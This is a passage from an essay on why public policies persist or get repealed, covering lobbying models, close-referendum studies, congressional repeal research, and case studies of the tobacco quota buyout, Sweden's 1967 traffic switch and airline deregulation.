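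These manufacturers wanted federal regulation to continue but did not ask for more of it. In the National Association of Manufacturers' *Joint Comments on DOE's Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on the “Process Rule”* (2026), 15 trade groups supported new procedural hurdles for stricter standards. They also asked the Department of Energy to follow the same procedures when loosening existing standards, because firms had built product lines and tooling around those standards. Cleary (2025), testifying to Congress for the home-appliance makers' association, wanted to end a six-yearly review that usually leads to tighter standards. But the association still wanted a national programme, because it displaces conflicting state requirements. Without a federal rule, these firms would probably face different rules in different states, which could cost them more.

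The lighting industry took opposite positions on two rules for the same product. When Congress restricted spending on enforcement of the 2007 light-bulb standards, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) objected that its members had invested millions of dollars in the change, according to EC&M's *NEMA Remains Committed to and Supportive of Lighting Standards*. But in March 2017 NEMA challenged a later Energy Department rule on bulbs in court. *Standard Light Bulbs and the Rule of Law* (NEMA, 2018) explains the lawsuit as an attempt to make the department follow the text of the 2007 law. That may well be true, but NEMA's members also had less invested in the later rule than in the 2007 standards.

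Carmakers have been much less attached to their rules. *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026) reports their warning that the old standards would force "drastic actions", including limits on sales of petrol and diesel vehicles. *Automakers back Trump administration's rollback of US fuel economy rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a group representing General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and others supported the government in a lawsuit over its much lower fuel-economy standards. Carmakers had invested heavily in electric models, so past investment alone does not predict which side a firm will take. They expected future compliance to cost more than the stricter standards would add to the value of those investments. An AI developer could make the same comparison.

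### If the opponents can lobby too

Coate and Morris acknowledge that their result depends critically on the assumption that only the firm lobbies. If the citizens could organise fully, they would outbid the firm, and the wasteful policy would end. With the firm in B, the policy-maker values the extra wealth from abolition at 2, and the firm will pay at most 6 to prevent it. The citizens therefore need to offer only slightly more than 4 to end a policy that costs them 10. If they could raise only 3, the firm could still keep the policy by paying just over 5.

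The beneficiaries have to organise as well. Suppose the policy is worth 1 to each of six identical firms, and they must contribute 2 in total to keep it. If each expects the others to pay nothing, it will also pay nothing, because the most it would pay is 1, which is not enough to save the policy. The policy then lapses even though it is worth 6 to them together. They might instead agree to pay a third of a unit each and keep it. Coate and Morris mention that a policy could make such agreements easier by showing the beneficiaries who they are, especially if it draws them to the same region.

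In practice, groups other than the regulated firms also lobby on efficiency standards. Facilities Dive reports that the Consumer Federation of America and other groups opposed the department's plan to bind itself when it tightens standards but not when it loosens them. Such groups matter even more for a rule whose costs recur, because the firms that pay have a continuing reason to seek repeal, while the public that benefits is poorly organised. If only firms lobbied, such a rule would usually be vulnerable unless it also protected them from rivals. When one survives, organised supporters or veto points may therefore explain why.

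### What still separates the two schools

Both schools would accept Coate and Morris's prediction that policies last longer when people have invested more in them, so evidence of investment cannot show which explanation is right. The schools differ over who bears the switching cost, whether keeping the policy is socially worthwhile, and whether its defenders need to organise.

In the model, only the firm loses from leaving B. Repeal costs it 6, or 4 after subtracting the contribution it no longer makes, and saves the citizens 10. The citizens could compensate the firm and still be better off, but this bargain is unlikely because they find it hard to organise, which also allowed the policy to survive. Historical institutionalists often study cases in which the public bears the cost of leaving a policy. Workers who face the double payment for pensions, for example, have no small group to compensate.

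Keeping the policy is never socially worthwhile in the model. Even after paying for the firm's move, society has 8 without the policy and only 4 with it. Keeping it is always worse because of the assumptions that the policy costs more than it gives the firm and that the firm would leave B without it. Historical institutionalists, by contrast, allow for cases in which the losses from switching would exceed the gains, so that even a government free of lobbyists would keep the old arrangement.

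Zhao (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, shows that such a government may also be right to wait when it is uncertain about the benefits of a change that would be hard to reverse. Suppose a stricter pollution limit could never be loosened, and would bring society a net gain of 10 if a chemical is harmful and a net loss of 8 if it is harmless. If the two are equally likely, adopting the limit now is worth 1 on average. Waiting for the evidence and adopting the limit only if the chemical is harmful is worth 5 on average, minus any damage in the meantime. However, Zhao's costs of changing policy can include the effects of lobbying, so a cautious regulator may still be responding partly to political power.

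In Coate and Morris's model, defenders must lobby to keep the policy. Without a contribution, the policy-maker would compare 8 with 4 and abolish it. But investment can also change policy through ordinary voting. In Dodyk's *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition* (2024), a government subsidises clean technology in districts that depend on polluting industries. Once enough districts have invested, their representatives form a majority for a carbon tax without any contributions from lobbyists. If enough people expect the tax, they may invest early and help create that majority. Fernandez and Rodrik's protected workers also need only to vote, so not every public-choice explanation requires organised lobbying.

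The clearest test would be a case where the policy's defenders lose their political influence but their investments remain intact. If lobbying kept the policy in place, repeal should follow fairly soon. If the cost of switching falls on the public and exceeds the benefits, the government is likely to keep the policy even without lobbying.

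## What studies of survival and repeal have found

Researchers seldom find a case in which a policy's defenders lose their influence but keep their investments. Most quantitative studies therefore address simpler questions about many policies, such as how long they last and what distinguishes those that end. Longevity alone does not prove lock-in, so the most informative study compares policies that voters narrowly passed with similar ones they narrowly rejected.

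### Referendums decided by a few votes

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) studied more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900, recording whether each policy, or some version of it, was in effect in later years. A referendum counted as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%.

Comparing all measures that passed with all that failed would be misleading. A measure that gets 70% of the vote would probably become law eventually even if it failed the first time, and one that gets 30% has poor prospects anyway. Measures that get 50.3% and 49.7% are much more alike, and the weather on polling day or another contest on the same ballot could have reversed either result.

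The regression discontinuity design uses this. Researchers plot a later outcome against the vote share, fit a separate line or curve on each side of the threshold, and measure the jump between them. Suppose each extra percentage point of the vote raises a policy's chance of being in force decades later by 2 points, and passage adds 40 points. A measure with 48% of the vote might then have a 34% chance, and one with 52% an 82% chance. The difference is 48 points, but 8 of them reflect the second measure's greater popularity. At the 50% threshold, the two lines are at 38% and 78%, and the 40-point jump between them is the effect of passage.

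Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses works only if the cases on either side are otherwise alike and nobody can push a result just over the line. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, checked both conditions for American towns that voted on preserving open land. Towns that passed or failed a measure by less than five points had similar incomes and levels of education. A statistical test found no sign of the excess of narrow wins and shortage of narrow losses that would be expected if campaigners could fix results. Estimates from a conventional comparison of winners and losers differed from the close-vote estimates by a factor of about ten.

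Freitas-Groff found that just under 80% of policies that narrowly passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short account of the dissertation, reports that passage raised the chance that a policy was in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later by 40 percentage points, across a wide range of topics.

These results come close to measuring lock-in as Coate and Morris define it, because the narrow losers stand in for the history that did not happen. If passing a policy never makes it less likely to be in force later, the policies divide as follows:

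| A century after the vote | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| In force whichever way the vote went | Just under 40% |
| In force only if voters passed it | About 40% |
| Not in force whichever way the vote went | Just over 20% |

The policies in the middle row meet both conditions for lock-in. Other policies may provoke a backlash, so that they would be in force today only if they had failed at first. If so, the locked-in share must be above 40%, because the backlash cases offset some of the locked-in cases in the averages. Freitas-Groff found only slight signs of backlash.

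The 100-year figure must come from votes held before about 1923, so it describes the policies of that period in the states Freitas-Groff covered. It may also overstate persistence for popular policies. In a simulation Freitas-Groff added to a later version of the paper, the effect of passage a century later was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because more of them would eventually have passed anyway.

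Losing campaigners may also get much of what they wanted from a different law. The data count later versions of the same policy, but not looser substitutes, such as a tax that shrinks an industry whose practices voters had declined to restrict. Freitas-Groff thinks this matters little, because substitutes should be easier to find in some fields than others, yet the results hardly differ by topic.

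Despite these reservations, the effect is much larger than many people had assumed. Charities that compare the value of political campaigns have often estimated that a successful one adds about five years of the policy. Even if the gap between winners and losers had been only 40 percentage points from the first day, passage would have added an average of 40 years of operation over the following century.

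### Declining attention

Freitas-Groff attributes most of this persistence to a loss of interest after the vote, rather than to lobbies or switching costs. Suppose a campaign to change a law takes 10 units of effort, and activists are usually willing to put in 4 but occasionally 12. They will put the question on the ballot when their interest is high. Interest then tends to fall back towards 4, which is too little for another campaign, so the losing side leaves the result alone whether the measure passed or failed. The result can last for decades even though half the voters would prefer the opposite.

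The fall in interest is an example of regression to the mean, which can happen without anyone changing their mind about the policy. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people did change their minds, or that having a policy in place increased support for it over time. This counts against one form of policy feedback, in which the public comes to support a law once it is in force.

The timing also fits, since many proposals that narrowly lost passed within a few years or decades, after which the gap between winners and losers levelled off. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passage has a half-life of about 50 years. If the effect had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have fallen to 25 percentage points after 100 years, but it was still about 40.

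Differences between policies provide more direct evidence. Policies were less persistent if they had received more news coverage well before the election or directly affected more people. People presumably kept paying attention to these subjects when they were not on the ballot. But the difference was modest, and Freitas-Groff found few other predictors of persistence. The rules for getting a measure onto the ballot made little difference, which fits poorly with an explanation based on veto points.

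A policy's importance also made little difference. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and used official forecasts of its effect on public finances, and neither measure predicted persistence. Trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal therefore do not explain the result. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often repeal such laws.

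The study is good evidence that neither school's mechanism is needed for persistence, but weaker evidence that switching costs are unimportant where they are high. Even if increasing returns were the main cause, one might expect policies with larger effects to last longer only if people had adapted to them more, and a large effect on the budget does not imply a large switching cost. A state can spend heavily on a grant that it could stop next year, while a cheap technical standard may be built into every house. A policy can also affect many people without requiring any of them to invest.

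Both schools also have difficulty explaining why failed proposals stay failed. More than 60% of the proposals that narrowly lost were still not in force a century later, although there was no programme for anyone to defend or build on. But people can also adapt to the absence of a policy. If voters narrowly reject a ban on small cages for hens, farmers may buy more of these cages, which would make a later ban more expensive.

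Policies that narrowly lost were also more likely to have since been adopted (nearly 40%) than those that narrowly won were to have disappeared (about 20%). This could happen because a policy in force acquires defenders or investments, or because state governments did more of everything as the century went on. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

A gap in public attention can also help organised groups. A referendum campaign briefly informs people who each have a little at stake, but afterwards only those with a lot at stake keep following the subject. Public-choice economists would expect this second group to get its way once the campaign is over. If that happened often, results should favour concentrated interests over time, but there is little sign of this because results are similar across topics and political leanings.

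Policies that survive because nobody pays attention to them are more like forgotten statutes than taxi medallions, whose owners have a financial reason to oppose repeal. Some of the policies in the middle row of the table may therefore be much easier to repeal than their age suggests.

### Trying again after a defeat

Interest in a proposal can persist after a vote. Gill and colleagues studied 1,640 referendums on land preservation that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, towns where a measure narrowly failed held on average 0.47 more referendums on the subject than towns where one narrowly passed. About 0.3 of that 0.47 came within the first year.

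Second attempts succeeded about half the time, and narrow losers passed an average of 0.28 more measures than narrow winners in the five years after the first vote. Narrow winners started with one approved measure and narrow losers with none, so the later votes reduced the average gap from 1 to 0.72, removing more than a quarter of the first vote's effect.

Campaigners did not seem to learn much from losing. Gill and colleagues found no systematic changes in the amount of money requested, how it would be raised or the date of the vote. Voters appeared to respond well when towns did make changes, but this part of the study covers only towns that chose to try again, so it can't establish that the changes caused the improvement.

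These votes differ from the ones in Freitas-Groff's data because many of them raise money for a particular purchase. A town that has bought a farm does not need to buy it again, and may hold no more referendums because its residents are satisfied. The study therefore measures how persistent the losing side is, but provides little evidence about whether anyone would try to reverse a successful referendum.

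Some proposals that narrowly lost are in force today because their supporters tried again, which reduces the 40-point gap and makes the first vote look less important. To remove the effect of later attempts, Freitas-Groff used a method that the economists Stephanie Cellini, Fernando Ferreira and Jesse Rothstein had developed for votes on school bonds. This raised the estimated effect of a successful campaign to around 60 points. The method assumes that winning has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one, which may not be true if voters become familiar with a subject.

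### Do policies win over the public?

Freitas-Groff's finding on public support seems to conflict with a large literature on policy feedback. Erik Gahner Larsen's 2019 review covers several dozen attempts to measure how policies change ordinary citizens' political attitudes and behaviour. The measured effects vary considerably, so a reformer can't infer much about any one policy from the average.

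The conflict is smaller than it looks. A pension may lead retired people to vote more often without changing anyone's opinion of pensions. A study of participation would count this as feedback, but a study of support would not. Researchers also tend to study programmes that people notice, such as pensions and health insurance. The referendums Freitas-Groff studied covered a much wider range, including many measures that most residents would never have thought about again.

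Studies of public opinion are also an incomplete test of whether feedback prevents repeal, because some of the strongest feedback works through organisations. A survey of attitudes to Swedish unemployment insurance, for example, could have missed its effect on union membership. A policy can also become more popular without becoming safer from repeal if its new supporters would not act to defend it.

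### Amendment and repeal in Congress

Freitas-Groff found a broadly similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums outside the United States. However, policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. Persistence seems to be lower when legislators can compromise, which a yes-or-no referendum does not allow.

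Other studies of Congress look only at policies that passed, to find what predicts their fate. In 2010 Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell used spending records to follow the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were more at risk when the partisan make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created them. Federal programmes can therefore end, and their survival depends in large part on whether their original supporters remain in office.

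This fits an explanation based on political power, but not necessarily one based on rents. A party may end its rivals' programme because it disagrees with it, however much the beneficiaries spend on lobbying. Spending records are also an imperfect measure of survival, because a programme can disappear from the accounts when Congress merges it with another, and a regulation that costs the government almost nothing may never appear in them.

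The coalition that passes a law also affects how long its terms last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amended significant laws. They found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable, particularly when the parties divided control of the government or the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Strong, unified coalitions were better able to entrench the policies they preferred. One might expect the reverse, since neither party has much reason to attack a law that both supported.

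A plausible reason is that a diverse coalition has to leave some disputes unresolved, and its members return to them later. If so, the laws least likely to be changed may be those that one side wrote without compromise, at least until that side loses power. Maltzman and Shipan also found that later political conditions and court decisions affected the chance of amendment.

Amendments are ambiguous evidence about lock-in because they can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. If a study counted each increase in Civil War pensions as a break with the original bargain, the law would appear unstable even though the programme was becoming more entrenched.

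Full repeals avoid this ambiguity, but they are uncommon. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Calculating a repeal rate would also require a count of the major laws that Congress could have repealed each year.

Birkhead and Ragusa found that repeals depended most on the majority party's ability to pass its own bills and on shifts in the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that veto points protect from change. In the earlier example of three bodies that must all agree, the interval covered tariffs between 10% and 30%. If an election lowered the highest rate preferred by any of the three from 30% to 18%, a tariff of 25% would fall outside the interval and all three would agree to cut it. The 25% rate could have lasted for decades and then ended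 within a year, with no change in its merits or in the cost of abandoning it.

The history of party control also affects repeal. In an article for LSE (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead consider the Republicans who took both chambers of Congress in 1995 after decades as the "permanent minority". Their model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's ideological unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208%, for example from 5% to about 15%. Greater unity had no effect for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, perhaps because such a party has already repealed most of what it dislikes.

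A united party that controls the government can still fail to repeal a law. *Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2020) opens with the Affordable Care Act, the health-insurance law known as Obamacare. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it over six years, but failed to repeal most of it when they controlled Congress and the White House in 2017. By then many people had insurance that depended on the law. This fits both path dependence and public choice, since these beneficiaries could vote and would have had to find new cover if the law were repealed.

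After Republicans regained unified control in the 2024 elections, Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* listed the Affordable Care Act, the CHIPS Act (which subsidises semiconductor factories) and the Inflation Reduction Act (which subsidises clean energy) among the possible targets for repeal. The budget law of July 2025 ended many of the clean-energy tax credits early but did not repeal the whole Inflation Reduction Act. A count of complete repeals could leave out a change that large. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* mentions several other ways to undo a statute, including withholding its funds, letting it expire and having the Supreme Court strike it down.

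The congressional studies all find that party politics affects when laws end, but switching costs may affect it too. Researchers can look up the number of seats each party held in 1911, but no comparable record shows how much people had invested around each law. If laws with high switching costs survive changes of party control and other laws do not, estimates from a model that includes only the parties will still show that the parties matter.

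### Policies that one signature could end

Executive orders are a president's written instructions to the federal government, and a new president can usually revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress. If veto points were the main reason policies last, executive orders should disappear much faster than statutes.

Many executive orders outlast the president who signed them. Lowande and Poznansky (2024) note in *Executive action that lasts* that presidents never formally revoke most executive actions, even though scholars usually regard the ease of reversal as a serious limit on such actions. Sharece Thrower's 2017 study of orders issued between 1937 and 2013 found that their survival depends on features of the order and on the politics that later presidents face.

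A low rate of revocation does not necessarily indicate lock-in, though. Some orders set up a commission that reports and then dissolves, which leaves nothing to revoke. Others contain instructions that any president would have given. Thrower's data track only orders that presidents issued, so they cannot show whether a successor would have issued the same order if it had not already existed. Close referendums allow that comparison, but executive orders have no equivalent threshold to narrowly pass or miss.

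Comparing orders with laws can also mislead because, as Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action*, the groups behind a policy may influence both its legal form and its survival. A strong group can get a law through Congress, while a weak one may have to settle for an order. Suppose that a new president undoes 10% of the policies that strong groups support and 50% of those that weak groups support, whatever their legal form. If every strong group has a law and every weak group has an order, the president will undo orders at five times the rate of laws, even though turning the orders into laws would not help those policies survive.

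Foster also allows for feedback. An order may strengthen the group that asked for it, perhaps by giving its members contracts or official positions, and so survive a successor who is determined to end it. To detect this, researchers would need to know how strong the group was before the order. If they measured its strength only afterwards, they could mistake an effect of the order for the reason the president issued it.

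### Why age is a poor guide to mechanism

Repeal seems to be rare for policies that have lasted a long time. If about 20% of the proposals that narrowly passed in Freitas-Groff's study were no longer in force after a century, the average net loss was about 0.2% a year. The gap between proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed also closed more slowly in later decades, although much of the early narrowing happened because failed proposals passed on a later attempt, not because states repealed those that had passed.

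A falling repeal rate would fit increasing returns, since people would have invested more in the older laws. But the rate also falls if fragile laws die first, as in the earlier example of laws with a 20% and a 2% yearly risk of repeal. This selection can lower the average rate even while each law becomes easier to repeal. If each law's yearly risk in that example rose steadily by a total of 2 percentage points over ten years, the average would still fall from 11% to about 6% by the eleventh year.

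Declining attention also makes repeal rates fall as laws age. If laws face three serious repeal campaigns in their first decade and none in their fourth, their repeal rate will probably fall even if each campaign would have had the same chance of success. Researchers could separate this from increasing returns by counting attempts as well as repeals. If attention is responsible, older laws should face fewer challenges, but those challenges should succeed about as often as challenges to newer laws. If switching costs are rising, challenges to older laws should fail more often.

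Even this comparison has a weakness, because campaigners choose their targets. They may leave an old law alone while its repeal looks hopeless and challenge it only when a scandal has weakened it. Researchers would then see challenges succeed quite often, even though the law had been almost impossible to remove for most of its life.

Freitas-Groff's design avoids part of the selection problem. Fragile and durable policies should be about equally common among proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed, so differences between policies cannot by themselves create the 40-point gap. They could still explain why the gap levels off. If some subjects return to the ballot every few years and others almost never do, the first result will soon stop affecting policy on the frequently contested subjects, and the remaining gap will come mostly from the others.

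The same design could better test switching costs. Before looking at what became of the policies, researchers would need to sort them by how much private investment they required. Suppose two measures each pass with 50.5% of the vote and get similar news coverage, but one makes builders adopt a new pipe fitting and the other changes the wording of a public notice. If increasing returns matter, the effect of passage should last longer for the pipe fitting than for the notice, and the difference should grow as more houses are built with the fitting.

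## How restrictions come to an end

Studies of many policies can estimate how often repeal happens. Case studies show in more detail how it happens, including who objected, what persuaded them and what the change cost. Explanations based on rents, switching costs and declining attention each imply a different pattern of repeal.

### Three sets of predictions

If rents hold a restriction in place, repeal should become possible when the rents shrink, or when another organised group finds the restriction costly enough to fight it. The people who collect the rents are likely to resist, even if they have invested in nothing except the right to collect them. Reformers can buy them out or exempt them from the change. Age should matter little by itself, because repeal would take as much value from a taxi licence issued in 1950 as from one issued last year.

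If switching costs are the obstacle, repeal should be easiest early, before people have built much around the rule, or later, when their equipment needs replacing anyway. Resistance should come from everyone who would have to convert, including people who earn no rent. Equipment that works under both the old and new rules would make the change cheaper, and a common date for switching would make it easier to coordinate.

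If declining attention explains lock-in, a restriction survives because nobody is trying to remove it. Repeal should then follow fairly soon after the subject returns to the agenda, with little organised resistance and no compensation.

| | Rents | Switching costs | Declining attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rents shrink, or a rival group organises | Conversion becomes cheaper | The subject returns to the agenda |
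| Who resists | Owners of the rents | Everyone who must convert | Few people |
| Useful concession | Buyout or exemption | Money, time or a common date | None |
| Effect of age | Little by itself | Harder while people keep building on the rule | Fewer attempts, but similar success |
| Likely form | Purchase of rights, or repeal with exemptions | Early reversal or planned conversion | Plain repeal |

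Veto points can delay any of these repeals.

### What the money is for

Both rents and switching costs can lead to compensation, so the basis of a payment is better evidence than the payment itself of which one reformers had to overcome. A city that pays taxi owners $200,000 for each licence is buying out a rent, while one that pays $1,500 towards a new meter is covering a switching cost. A retired owner who leases the licence to a driver would qualify for the first payment but not the second, because the owner has no meter to replace.

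Governments can also reduce losses without paying cash. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) discusses delays, partial implementation and grandfathering, which keeps existing investments under the old rules. Grandfathering reduces losses only for the people it covers. *Legislative Compromise and Tax Transition Policy* (Doran 2007) uses the example of American state and local bonds, whose interest is free of federal income tax.

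Suppose one of these bonds pays $50 a year indefinitely and sells for $1,000. If Congress taxed the interest at 20%, investors who wanted a 5% return after tax would pay only $800. Grandfathering would save existing bondholders from that $200 loss. But a city planning to borrow for a school would still face higher interest on new bonds, and traders who specialised in such bonds would lose business, so both would have a reason to oppose the change.

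Kaplow compares the risk of a change in the law with the risk of a natural disaster. If people expect the government to pay for flood damage, they have less reason to avoid building on a flood plain. Likewise, investors who expect compensation for repeal will pay more for assets whose value depends on a bad law. This is a good argument against promising compensation in advance, but by the time a legislature considers repeal, the investments already exist.

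Doran is more concerned with how a reform gets enough votes. American legislators decide case by case whether to soften the losses from a tax change, which gives them something to bargain with. When Congress repealed the investment tax credit in 1986, for example, it allowed steel companies to claim cash for credits they had not yet used. Doran argues that a fixed policy on such relief, whether generous or strict, would lead legislators to compromise by scaling back the reform itself. If so, compensation tends to go to the losers whose support the reform needs, not necessarily to those who lose most.

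### The tobacco buyout

Federal limits on tobacco production lasted from 1938 until 2004 (Capehart 2005, *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*). The Department of Agriculture assigned quotas to farms with a history of growing tobacco, and limited the total to keep prices up. A farmer without enough quota had to rent more. By 2002 there were about 57,000 tobacco farms and about 359,000 absentee quota owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. As with taxi medallions, many of the rents went to people who no longer did the work.

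On 22 October 2004, President George W. Bush signed the law that ended the tobacco quotas. Quota owners received $7 per pound of quota and active growers received $3, in ten annual instalments. The Congressional Research Service (2005) put the total at about $9.6 billion. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for it through a special charge.

Most of the tobacco buyout money compensated quota owners for lost rents. Absentee owners received $7 per pound of quota even though they had no barns or machinery to convert. Brown (2013), in *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*, reports that by 2012 the government had paid $4.11 billion directly to former quota owners and $1.74 billion to growers. These figures only roughly separate rents from switching costs, because many growers also owned quota and received both payments.

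The government's price of $7 a pound was generous to tobacco quota owners. In Kentucky in 2001, quota sold for an average of $2.58 a pound and rented for $0.62 a pound per year. At 5% interest, a permanent income of $0.62 would be worth $12.40, so buyers were paying as if the rent had a 19% chance of ending each year. The $7 was spread over ten years, which made it worth roughly $5.50 at the start, still more than twice the 2001 market price. Congress therefore compensated owners for much of the risk of losing the rent, even though that risk had already lowered the market price.

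The timing partly fits the prediction that repeal follows a fall in rents. Cigarette exports declined after 1997, and the government cut quotas for the two main kinds of tobacco, flue-cured and burley, by 52% and 57%. But growers competed for the remaining quota, and the rent per pound rose by about 70% between the mid-1990s and 2003. Total rents therefore fell by only about a fifth for flue-cured tobacco and a quarter for burley. Owners still had a good income to defend, but the low sale prices of quota suggest they did not expect it to last.

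Growers and absentee owners also had different interests. The average North Carolina tobacco farmer harvested about 45,000 pounds in 2002, and growers of flue-cured tobacco typically rented about two-thirds of their quota, which would cost about $19,000 a year at the 2003 average rent. If the price of tobacco fell by 20% from its 2004 support level after repeal, the farmer would lose about $15,000 in sales but save the $19,000 in rent. A farmer who owned all the quota would lose the $15,000 without any saving in rent. Many growers could therefore gain from repeal even before counting the buyout, which would pay the average North Carolina farmer about $239,000 over ten years.

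Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, was a powerful ally. Manufacturers stood to save about $270 million a year if American tobacco became 60 cents a pound cheaper, far less than the $960 million a year the buyout cost them. But they could also expect cheaper foreign tobacco, and could pass some of the buyout's cost on to smokers. Philip Morris and many public-health groups wanted Congress to combine the buyout with new powers for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, but the final bill left these powers out.

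The Agricultural and Food Policy Center's *Tobacco Policy* suggests that the quota programme had survived partly because some health groups liked its high prices and limits on production. Their support would have mattered less once cigarette makers could replace American tobacco with imports. By 2000, half the tobacco in American-made cigarettes was already foreign, according to *The Inevitable End of the Tobacco Program*, an opinion article in Carolina Journal.

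The buyout also dealt with the risk, identified by Fernandez and Rodrik, that winners may stop compensating losers once a reform has passed. Brown reports that many recipients sold their future instalments to financial institutions. They got their money at once, and any later Congress that wanted to stop the payments would have had to fight those institutions.

Switching costs seem to have been less of an obstacle. *The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) reports that the number of tobacco farms fell by more than half in the year after the buyout. Between 2004 and 2007, the average flue-cured crop grew from 32 acres to 84. Such quick changes would be surprising if leaving the quota system had required large new investments. However, the buyout payments may have made the changes easier, and giving up tobacco may still have been expensive for the farmers who did so.

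Foreign competition might have forced the programme to end even without a buyout. Dohlman and colleagues attribute both this reform and a similar one for peanuts in 2002 mainly to global competition. The federal government paid peanut quota owners about $1.3 billion and made peanut farmers eligible for the subsidies that corn and cotton growers already received. Congress ended the restriction on peanut supply but continued to support the farmers, as one might expect if they were still a strong lobby.

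### Sweden's change of sides

Swedes had driven on the left since the eighteenth century, although their neighbours drove on the right. In a referendum in 1955, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway, and at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967 traffic across the country switched to the right.

Nobody earned much of a rent from driving on the left, but no driver could safely change sides alone. Gradual change, which eases many other reforms, would have been disastrous, so the government had to change all drivers' expectations at once. It spent years publicising the date and banned most private traffic for several hours during the switch.

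The change cost about 628 million kronor, or $120 million at the time. Workers moved road signs and rebuilt junctions, and bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side. Several cities gave up most or all of their trams rather than convert them. The state paid much of the cost and raised money for it through a special tax on vehicles. Unlike the tobacco payments, this money was spent on replacing or altering physical equipment, and nobody received compensation for losing the right to drive on the left.

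Sweden's switch to driving on the right was cheaper because most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, as cars in right-driving countries do. Delay would have raised the other costs of the switch, since traffic was growing quickly and engineers were designing new roads for driving on the left.

Political institutions are a more plausible explanation than declining attention for when Sweden switched to driving on the right. Politicians had argued about the change for decades and voters had recently rejected it by a huge margin, so declining attention does not explain the timing. The referendum was only advisory, however, and the main parties agreed on the reform, so Parliament could impose it despite the vote. Without that agreement, the same switching costs might have kept Sweden driving on the left for much longer.

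### Airline deregulation

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that drew attention to California and Texas, where airlines flying only within the state were outside the Board's control and charged much lower fares. Two years later President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair the Board. Kahn's Board was already approving cheaper fares and new routes when Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The Board's control of routes ended in 1981 and its control of fares in 1983, and it closed at the end of 1984.

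Most airlines and their unions opposed the bill at first, although United, the largest airline, supported reform. The opponents' defeat is surprising if organised producers usually get the regulation they want. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) that the opponents lost because economists had given officials a persuasive case for reform. It appealed to conservatives who disliked regulation and to liberals who wanted to protect consumers, at a time when inflation worried both. Political leaders could therefore gain by supporting reform even though its beneficiaries had barely organised.

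Sam Peltzman defended the economic theory of regulation in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), arguing that regulation can use up the rents it creates, which leaves producers with less reason to support it. The Civil Aeronautics Board set fares but did not stop airlines from adding flights on their existing routes, so they competed by flying more often. Suppose a flight costs $6,000 to operate and each ticket costs $100. With 100 passengers, the airline makes a profit of $4,000. If rival flights reduce the number to 60, the profit disappears even though the fare is the same. In the early 1970s, roughly half the seats on American airlines were empty.

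Eroded profits help explain why the airlines' resistance weakened, but not why most of them resisted in the first place. Presumably some routes were still lucrative, and airline workers had good wages to protect. Peltzman acknowledged that trucking fits his theory less well, because trucking companies and their drivers still earned substantial rents when Congress deregulated their industry in 1980. Derthick and Quirk's explanation covers both industries more easily but is harder to use for prediction, because many policies survive even though economists have persuasive arguments against them.

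Airlines' switching costs were low because they could use the same planes and crews on different routes. Forty years of regulation had produced many habits and contracts, but little equipment that would be useless without regulation. The repeal also resembles what the declining-attention explanation predicts, because it came within four years of the hearings and gave the airlines no cash. However, the opposition was much better organised than that explanation implies.

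Congress made some concessions in the Airline Deregulation Act. Small towns that feared losing their flights got a guarantee of subsidised service for ten years, which later Congresses extended and then made permanent. The Act also promised monthly payments to airline workers who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but Congress never provided the money. The workers' experience supports Fernandez and Rodrik's warning that promises of compensation may not be kept. The towns may have kept their subsidy because they still had representatives in Congress who could demand it every year.

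Exemptions for incumbents survived at a few crowded airports. From 1986 the government let airlines at four of them keep most of their existing take-off and landing slots and sell them to one another. A newcomer could in principle fly any route, but might first have to buy a slot from an established rival. Deregulation had removed the general limit on entry, but the tradable slots still restricted entry at these airports, much as taxi licences do.

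### Looser rules for genetic research

In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms with airlocks.

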